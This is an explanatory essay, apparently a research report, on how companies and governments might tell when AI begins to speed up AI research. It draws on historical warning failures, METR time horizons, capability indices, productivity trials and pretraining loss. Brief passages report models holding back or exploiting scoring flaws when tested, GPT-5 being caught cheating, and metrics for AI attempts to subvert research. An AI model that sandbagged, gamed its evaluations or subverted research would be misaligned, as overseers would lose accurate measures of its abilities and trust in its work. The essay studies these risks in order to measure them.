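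1973 allows a fairer test because October can be compared with a similar scare that spring. In April the Mossad's source had used his code word for imminent war, military intelligence had doubted him, and no attack came. By October Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from 2, and Soviet families were leaving. Israeli officers could see these differences at the time, so their mistake isn't apparent only in hindsight.

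Betts is therefore right that the evidence was good enough, but his emphasis on politicians' disbelief fits this case less well, because Zeira and his deputy themselves told ministers that war was unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, nevertheless put the regular army on high alert on 5 October, as INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* notes. Oren (2022) writes in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* that Israelis still argue over whether intelligence officers or politicians deserve more of the blame.

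### The cases people forget

Famous disasters are a poor sample of how governments respond to warnings. Thwarted attacks are far more common than successful ones but attract less attention, according to War Room, a US Army War College publication. Ikani adds that governments often keep their successes secret and that a successful warning can look like a false alarm. If Israel had mobilised in September 1973 and Egypt had then called off its attack, many Israelis would have concluded that King Hussein of Jordan was wrong to warn them of one.

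People also forget most false alarms. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. After satellites photographed Soviet territory, a September 1961 estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Even the fission case was partly a false alarm. Szilard and the others were right about the physics, but they feared above all that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having one.

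A forecaster can have an excellent record without ever raising an alarm. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. The official said he was wrong only twice. That would make him right about 96% of the time, even though he would have given no warning of war in 1914 or 1939.

False alarms can also make the next warning easier to dismiss. Elazar had wrongly expected war in May 1973 and, according to Betts, found it harder to challenge the intelligence officers in October. In early 2022 the United States warned its allies that Russia might invade Ukraine. France and Germany were unconvinced, Ikani writes, partly because they remembered the mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

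### What carries over to AI research

Evidence about AI research is scattered, much as evidence about Japan was in 1941. Each frontier developer keeps its records secret from its rivals and most officials for commercial reasons. Developers could also have a concept of their own, such as the belief that AI research cannot speed up much until AI has a good researcher's judgement. An executive who believes this might explain away months of faster progress, just as Zeira's analysts explained away tanks. Israel's lack of a defence plan is perhaps the most useful warning, since a government that puts off planning because it expects clear notice will have nothing ready if the notice comes late.

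Recognising an AI crunch period differs from recognising a surprise attack in two ways. Egypt worked hard to deceive Israel. Of some 4,000 Egyptian soldiers whom Israel later captured, only one had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th. AI developers don't have to see through an enemy's deception to learn whether their own research has sped up, although outsiders may have to overcome the developers' secrecy. But while an attack is beyond doubt within minutes, AI research could accelerate for months without any event that forces doubters to change their minds.

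AI research also produces no evidence as clear as radioactive debris. Chemists in different countries could test the same sample and get the same answer, whereas a developer's evidence consists of test scores, work records and staff opinions, all of which people can interpret differently. There is also no cheap substitute for faster AI research, as there was for chlorofluorocarbons. One helpful similarity to the ozone case is that a few companies make the product and governments know who they are.

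The development of nuclear fission is the closest historical match to an AI crunch period. A few specialists saw the danger first and disagreed about how likely it was, and they hurried because they feared a rival. Secrecy then hid their progress, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He concluded from this that both governments must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

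Before the Soviet test, Strauss got his air-sampling system even though the CIA thought a Soviet bomb was probably years away. People who disagree about when AI will transform AI research could likewise agree to start measuring its effect now, since the measurements would be useful whoever is right.

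## Can tests show how close AI is to human researchers when its abilities are uneven?

People could start measuring how much of a researcher's work AI can already do. In November 2026 OpenAI published such figures for its coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

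METR's results that month were just as uneven. Models could complete software tasks that take an expert about a week. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement is harder to train than coding, because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

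Because AI's abilities are uneven, it won't reach "human level" on a particular day. Suppose people score 100 at both programming and judgement, and a model scores 150 at programming and 50 at judgement. Its average is also 100, though it is better than people at programming and worse at judgement. If programming counts for three-quarters of the total, the model's average rises to 125 without any change in its abilities.

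Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by capping the credit for each ability. They divided human intelligence into ten domains, using a theory that underlies many IQ tests, and gave each domain 10% of the total. A model gets full marks in a domain when it matches a well-educated adult, and nothing extra for doing better. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. They acknowledge that the total can still mislead, because a model that scored 90% but couldn't store new memories would be like a person with amnesia. The ten domains also don't cover choosing a research project. A model could score 100% and still be a poor researcher, as most well-educated adults would be.

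### How METR measures ability in hours

METR puts all its tasks on one scale, the time they take a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps:

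1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Staff then look for cheating and correct the scores.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
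4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a 50% horizon of two hours and k = 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

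A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for models released since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. In January Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year,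 with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

Time-horizon estimates become very uncertain once tasks last many hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. Someone who took a 12-hour horizon as the sign of a crunch period could have placed its start anywhere from about four months early to nearly nine months late.

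Errors in the human timings affect the trend less than they affect the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for such errors. A consistent error as large as the differences between people could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, since an error that affects all models alike doesn't change the slope. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

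The choice of tasks also affects how fast AI seems to progress. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so progress seemed 22% faster although no model had changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a related problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

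### Are the tasks like real research?

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can check. METR acknowledges that they resemble work given to a new freelancer more than the usual work of a researcher who knows the project well. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with data on how AI performs inside companies. Going by benchmarks, the best models of September 2026 should have succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. When Naam used the same models for both measurements, the gap was still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

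The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Naam extrapolated these models' horizons from a capabilities index rather than using horizons measured by METR. Some of the tasks staff give to agents may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Impossible tasks matter a great deal when the standard is 80% success. If 15% of tasks had no solution, the 80% horizon of the model in the earlier example would fall from 30 minutes to 7½, even though its ability had not changed.

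In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is far longer than 12 minutes, and the human direction explains much of the difference. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An agent may therefore finish several days' work if someone corrects it, but be reliable for only a few minutes' work without help.

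### Long tests are expensive

A test saturates when the best models solve nearly everything in it, so it can no longer show which of them is better. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added much longer tasks.

But long tasks are scarce because people have to do them first. The January revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, but only to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An earlier, incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years, according to a reply in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 160 hours would require 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. If horizons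 keep doubling every 3.6 months, models that now manage 40-hour tasks will manage 160-hour tasks in about seven months.

METR can save time by estimating how long people would take instead of timing them, as it already does more often for long tasks, but this makes the horizons less certain. Other researchers have assembled 134 tasks on which experts spent 57 hours on average, so long tests are possible, but they can't be as numerous or as carefully timed as short ones.

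A small set of tasks is also easier to train for. *How to game the METR plot* notes that many of the tasks lasting a few hours were cybersecurity contests. It therefore suggests that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests, which would make the model look better at research than it was.

Models may also notice that they are being tested, and could then hold back and look weaker than they are, or exploit a flaw in the scoring and look stronger. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for both, partly by using AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back, but caught it cheating many times. Reviewing a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

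Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in the title of their November update that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". METR's tests are therefore becoming less precise just as a crunch period may be approaching.

### One score from many benchmarks

A capabilities index depends less on any single set of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the Epoch Capabilities Index. It can't simply average the scores, because most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch assumes instead that

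score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Take a benchmark with a = 1. A model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, and a model that scores 88% is two units above.

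The order of the models is fairly reliable, but the distances between them depend on the assumed curve. Similar methods that psychologists use to measure human intelligence have the same weakness. On the benchmark above, Epoch treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same improvement as a rise from 50% to 73%. Nobody has shown that the two steps are equal in any other sense, and a different curve could fit the scores just as well. The scale is also a matter of convention, and when Epoch changed it, GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150.

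*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have lately advanced about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is a capability index, on which measuring pace means comparing distances along a scale. If a unit near the top of the scale takes less real improvement than a unit lower down, the pace of progress could seem to double when it had not.

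Something like this may have happened in 2024, when the Epoch index began to rise faster. Developers were introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and researchers were writing many new benchmarks in mathematics and coding, where such models do well. The newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Epoch's formula corrects for this only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape. Epoch found the same acceleration in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but those also rely on newer reasoning tests for the stronger models, so they are weak confirmation.

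The same improvement can look enormous or modest depending on the scale. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. That gain of 426 minutes was larger than all previous progress. An index rises roughly in line with the number of doublings, and on that scale the gain was 1.3 doublings, or under five months of progress at the recent rate. Some of the gain was probably noise, since commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was close to the earlier trend.

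### Two opinions of one model

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company, has a model that does 95% of research work faster than people but is bad at choosing what to try. A researcher there spends 5 hours choosing and planning an experiment, then 95 hours building it, running it and analysing the results. One in four of the researcher's ideas works. The model can do those 95 hours of work in 5 hours. It can also choose ideas almost instantly, but only one in a hundred of them works.

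| Who chooses | Who does the rest | Hours per attempt | Attempts per success | Hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Researchers | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Researchers | Model | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Model | Model | 5 | 100 | 500 |

Two observers accept every number in the table but disagree about whether the model is close to human level. One says it is, because it does nearly all of a researcher's work and Larkfield now gets results ten times as fast. The other says it isn't, because the model on its own would be slower than researchers with no AI and would use 25 times as many experiments. They disagree because the first is judging how much the model adds to a research staff, while the second is judging whether it could replace that staff.

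The model falls just short of parity in Cotra's sense, because Larkfield would be worse off without its people (500 hours per success) than without its AI (400 hours). If 2% of the model's ideas worked instead of 1%, it would need only 250 hours per success on its own, which is well past parity. Yet its time horizon could stay the same, because METR's software tasks come with the goal chosen. To detect the change, Larkfield would have to let the model try a thousand or more of its own ideas, using chips that the researchers want for theirs.

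## How can a company tell whether AI is speeding up its own research?

At Larkfield, researchers who use the company's model get results ten times as fast as before. That figure is their researcher speedup. Larkfield's pace of progress will have risen by much less, because its chips don't arrive any sooner.

A company can measure how much more its researchers do with AI and calculate how much this should speed up progress, or it can measure the pace of progress and calculate how much AI must have helped. Either way, it needs a formula that relates the amount of work researchers do to the pace of progress.

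### The labour it takes to double the pace

Cotra used such a formula to estimate that keeping the pace doubled for some months takes perhaps ten times the labour. Let s be the share of normal growth in capability that comes from better algorithms, with the rest coming from training compute (the computation used to train models). Let a be the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then

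pace = (1 − s) + s × a

A pace of 2 therefore requires a = 1 + 1/s. Cotra uses values of a from 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

To connect a with researchers' work, Cotra combines labour and experiments in a Cobb–Douglas function, the formula economists most often use for production from several inputs:

a = labour^α × experiments^(1 − α)

Labour and experiments are expressed as multiples of what the company would otherwise have had, and α measures how much labour matters. If labour and experiments matter equally (α = ½) and AI adds no chips, a is the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes 4 to 9 times the labour at first.

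The labour needed to sustain the faster pace then grows as researchers use up the easy ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that a company used to need 40% more research input each year to keep up its old pace. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, six months of research produces what used to be 15 months of progress. The company is then 9 months further along than its normal growth in staff and chips allows for. Under these assumptions, the necessary labour rises from about 6 times the normal amount to about 10 times after six months, and to about 17 times after a year.

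Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants isn't equivalent, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring, however many people it hired.

Each assumption makes a large difference. The first row of this table assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of normal growth, that labour and experiments matter equally, and that ideas get no harder to find. Each later row changes one assumption.

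| Assumption | Labour needed to double the pace |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 times |
| Algorithms supply half of normal growth | 9 times |
| Algorithms supply all of it | 4 times |
| Training compute also grows 1.5 times as fast as before | 5 times |
| Researchers also get twice the chips for experiments | 3 times |
| Experiments don't matter (α = 1) | 2.5 times |
| Labour matters half as much as experiments (α = ⅓) | 16 times |
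| Ideas get harder to find, as in the illustration, for six months | 10 times |

The Cobb–Douglas function assumes that enough extra labour can make up for missing experiments, but there may be a limit. If perfect choice of experiments could at most double algorithmic progress, and algorithms account for half of growth, then the pace could never exceed 1.5 times the original without more chips, however good the AI became. But AI that catches mistakes before an expensive experiment starts has much the same effect as extra chips, so less labour would be needed.

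### Eight times as much code

Code is the easiest part of a researcher's work to count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. But this share could rise to 100% without anyone getting more done. The volume of code is a little more informative. Anthropic reported that each contributor added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, argued that this increase implied a researcher speedup of more than 2x, according to METR's *Notes*, a list of its less polished research.

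Kwa also reasons from a Cobb–Douglas function. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps them only with code. If code and other work matter equally, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 (√8) times as productive.

The overall speedup hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would write this much more of it only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast, in one version of the model. They would then have much more time for everything else, and the overall speedup would be 2.7. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of their time on it, so AI would have to make coding only about 5 times as fast, and the overall speedup would be 2.9.

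In Cotra's formula, a researcher speedup of 2.8 makes algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast (√2.8), which raises the overall pace to between 1.3 and 1.5 times what it was. So an eightfold rise in code output, taken at face value, is consistent with models improving only a third to a half faster than before. Kwa has guessed that a speedup of about 3.5 would double the pace of research, well below Cotra's 10, but that figure gives labour slightly more weight than experiments and leaves out both the growing supply of training chips and the fact that easy ideas get used up.

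The eightfold figure may overstate the real increase, though. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's AI-written code is twice as long as it needs to be, the real increase is fourfold and the researcher speedup is 2. If nobody would have bothered to write half of the remaining code by hand, the speedup is also reduced, to only 1.4, and the overall pace rises by about a tenth. Kwa considered such discounts and still thought a speedup of more than 2 was likely, but a METR colleague, Nate Rush, thought the argument relied too heavily on a single number.

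Anthropic could settle some of this by, for example, having AI remove every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and comparing how much is left. Asking staff might help less, because many of them no longer read the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Feeling faster and being faster

The most direct way to measure researcher speedup is a randomised trial. In one by METR (2025), experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

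The result applies only to the AI tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their code unusually well. It still weakens the evidence from any staff survey, because these professionals were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. At the time, METR thought such trials were a promising way to get early warning that AI research was being automated.

Within a year the trial design had become unreliable, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February. Newer models seemed to speed programmers up in a follow-up, but some programmers refused to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to make that work much faster and didn't want to do it by hand. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most. If AI let a programmer do half of their tasks four times as fast and didn't help with the rest, and the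 programmer withheld the first half, the trial would find no speedup.

Many programmers had also begun to run several agents at once. Suppose someone used to finish one task an hour, and now supervises four agents that each take two hours per task. Each task takes twice as long, but the person finishes two an hour. A trial that times individual tasks would record a slowdown even though output had doubled.

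A frontier developer could avoid both problems by taking AI away from whole teams, chosen at random, for a month and comparing what they achieved with what other teams achieved. But the more AI helps, the more such a trial would slow the developer's research, and a month may be too short to judge research. METR has tried a less disruptive approach, using 5,305 records of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate an upper limit on how much time AI saved them.

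### What the companies count

When OpenAI announced its automated research intern in September 2026, it published figures on how its research staff use agents. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000 a day. In November, Udinmwen reported bills of up to $23,000 a day.

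An hour of agent work may be worth much more or less than an hour of human work, since an agent may write in an hour what takes a person a week, or spend the hour repeating a mistake. If the two were worth the same, OpenAI's research labour would have roughly quadrupled. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output.

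The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though OpenAI had far more chips by then. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions in one of the main internal help channels also declined. These declines are harder to explain by extra chips or wasted effort, and they suggest that agents had removed a real cause of delay.

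OpenAI concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but did not say by how much. The company warned that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures, because the tasks AI does worst will take up more and more of researchers' time. In a follow-up in November, OpenAI grouped its measures into inputs (such as agent use), process (such as researchers' own opinions) and outputs (including lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index). Of these three outputs, only the index measures whether the models improved, since code and experiments are only means to that end.

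Anthropic announced its own measures eleven days after OpenAI's September post. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that they cover how much of the company's research and development AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify. Bodkin and colleagues report that by August Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

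These shares are compatible with very different speedups. Suppose they are shares of the time the work used to take, and Claude does its 26% almost instantly. If AI saves no time on the rest, the whole job goes 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). If AI also halves the time for the 64% on which it only collaborates, the job goes about 2.4 times as fast (1 / 0.42).

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. To see how far automation has gone, a company could track how its researchers spend their time, how many it employs, and how much of its budget goes to computing power instead of people. Other metrics concern control, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, what agents have permission to do, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. Chan and colleagues suggest that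 governments collect some of these metrics confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They think the metrics work best in combination. For example, a rise in both the high-stakes decisions AI makes and the defects people find in its work would be more worrying than a rise in only one.

Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has said which values of these measures should cause alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures, but neither has named a level of agent use or AI-led work at which it would slow down. Bodkin and colleagues instead propose an oral examination in which staff explain a piece of research to an independent auditor without AI help, and stop work on it if they can't. This would give a company a clear rule, but it tests whether people still understand the research, and they could still understand it even if it sped up dramatically.

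The objection is right about agent hours and shares of work, but it doesn't apply to every measure. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is set at a specific value, a doubled pace of progress. It would be difficult to set a comparable threshold for agent hours, because nobody yet has the data to convert them into a pace of progress. Ten agent-workdays per human workday could mean that the company has been transformed or that much of the agents' work is wasted.

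### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

A company can also measure how well its models predict text before any further training. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

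OpenAI published its record of this measure on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most of what models can do comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that companies should compare their models' losses and use them to set shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record would help competitors, but considered the need for shared measures more urgent.

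GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI averages over tokens in the usual way, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

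OpenAI's record covers 13 models, all tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

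This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the earlier rate was very low because loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through training done after pretraining. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capabilities index and o3 scored 149.

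Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress a model's loss fails to capture, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Tracking loss alone could therefore miss around half of progress, although closed models may differ.

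The record may also contain errors. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little text left over for testing. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the bend.

However, two capabilities indices show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that researchers at METR suggested a reason on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use long written reasoning, so a lower loss needn't lead to a proportionate gain on benchmarks. This is only a hypothesis, so a company with both measures would still have to explain why one shows a dramatic acceleration and the other doesn't.

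### Was AI the cause?

Even a real acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Much of the sudden fall in loss could then be explained by ordinary human work that was released all at once and run on chips that had become available in the meantime. On this view, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If it continues through 2027, the explanation will look much weaker.

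New training methods can have a similar effect. In a comment on *Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up in much the same way in late 2025. People attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because agents were too weak at the time. Anthropic may have benefited from the same kind of training, only later. Epoch AI found that one index didn't accelerate with the others after reasoning models arrived. That index is based on a test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. A new method can therefore speed up progress on some tests without affecting it on others.

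A company can investigate this better than outsiders because it knows which improvements went into each model. It could list the changes that made its latest model more efficient, measure what each one contributed by training small models with and without it, and record how much of the work AI did. If most of the gain came from ideas that people had in 2024, agents could have helped people finish those ideas sooner, but not discover them. The company would still have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, the same difficulty that caused METR's trials to fail.

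### Which measures move first

A leading indicator changes before the pace of progress does, and a lagging one changes afterwards. Chan and colleagues treat tests of AI on research tasks as leading indicators, because AI must be able to do the work before anyone can hand the work to it. Bodkin and colleagues call the same tests, along with staff opinions, lagging proxies for how much research AI has automated. Chan and colleagues have the better case on tests, since a company can run them before it uses a model. Staff can only form opinions of a model after using it, but those opinions may still come months before better models appear.

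| Measure | When it moves, relative to the pace of progress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on research tasks | Before | Researchers may not use the ability |
| Agent hours and spending | Before | Include wasted work |
| Share of work that AI leads | Before | Leaves out how much time AI saves |
| Code and experiments | Before | Volume can rise without better research |
| Staff surveys and productivity trials | Before, once staff use the model | People misjudge their speed, and trials lose the most useful tasks |
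| Pretraining loss | After the research, but before the finished model | Omits later training |
| Capabilities index | After | Needs several models to show a trend |
| Number of researchers and share of budget spent on computing | Probably after | Also depend on hiring plans and chip prices |
| Reviews of past defects | After | Defects may take months to appear |

Pretraining loss is useful because it is available before capability scores. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss record, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a new idea can't affect loss until someone has trained a model with it. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so an improvement found in January might not affect a leading model's loss until May, and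 might take longer still to affect its capability scores.

Larkfield could use the early measures to make a prediction and the late ones to check it. If its analysts estimate in February that researchers work three times as fast, Cotra's formula predicts a pace of about 1.4 to 1.5. They could record that prediction and the expected growth in the company's chip supply before the next model finishes training. If the pace turned out to be 1.1, they would have reason to suspect that much of the extra work was worthless or that experiments were the constraint. If it reached 2 with no unexpected growth in chips, AI might be helping more than the staff realised.

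## Did Anthropic recognise its own acceleration in 2026?

Anthropic faced Larkfield's problem in reality in 2026. It had committed to treating a doubled pace of progress as a threshold, so it had to decide whether its own pace had doubled. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, but it based this on models it expected to build rather than those it already had.

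### Two ways to meet the threshold

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. It can build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can double its pace of progress, which it distinguishes from doubling its researchers' productivity.

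To test for a doubling, Anthropic has to compare its pace with the progress it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has sustained without such help. It also has to be plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power, and the trend has to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The test of cause is fairly easy to pass, because Anthropic doesn't have to prove how much slower it would have been without AI.

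The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. Cotra dates this version of the policy to July 2026. Since index scores lag behind research, a company that waited to observe a doubling would always act late. But outsiders can check an expectation only if the company shows them its forecasts.

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to record critical AI development activity, watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and publish progress reports for outside review. If it wrongly decided it was still below the threshold, it could start these precautions late.

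### A survey of sixteen people

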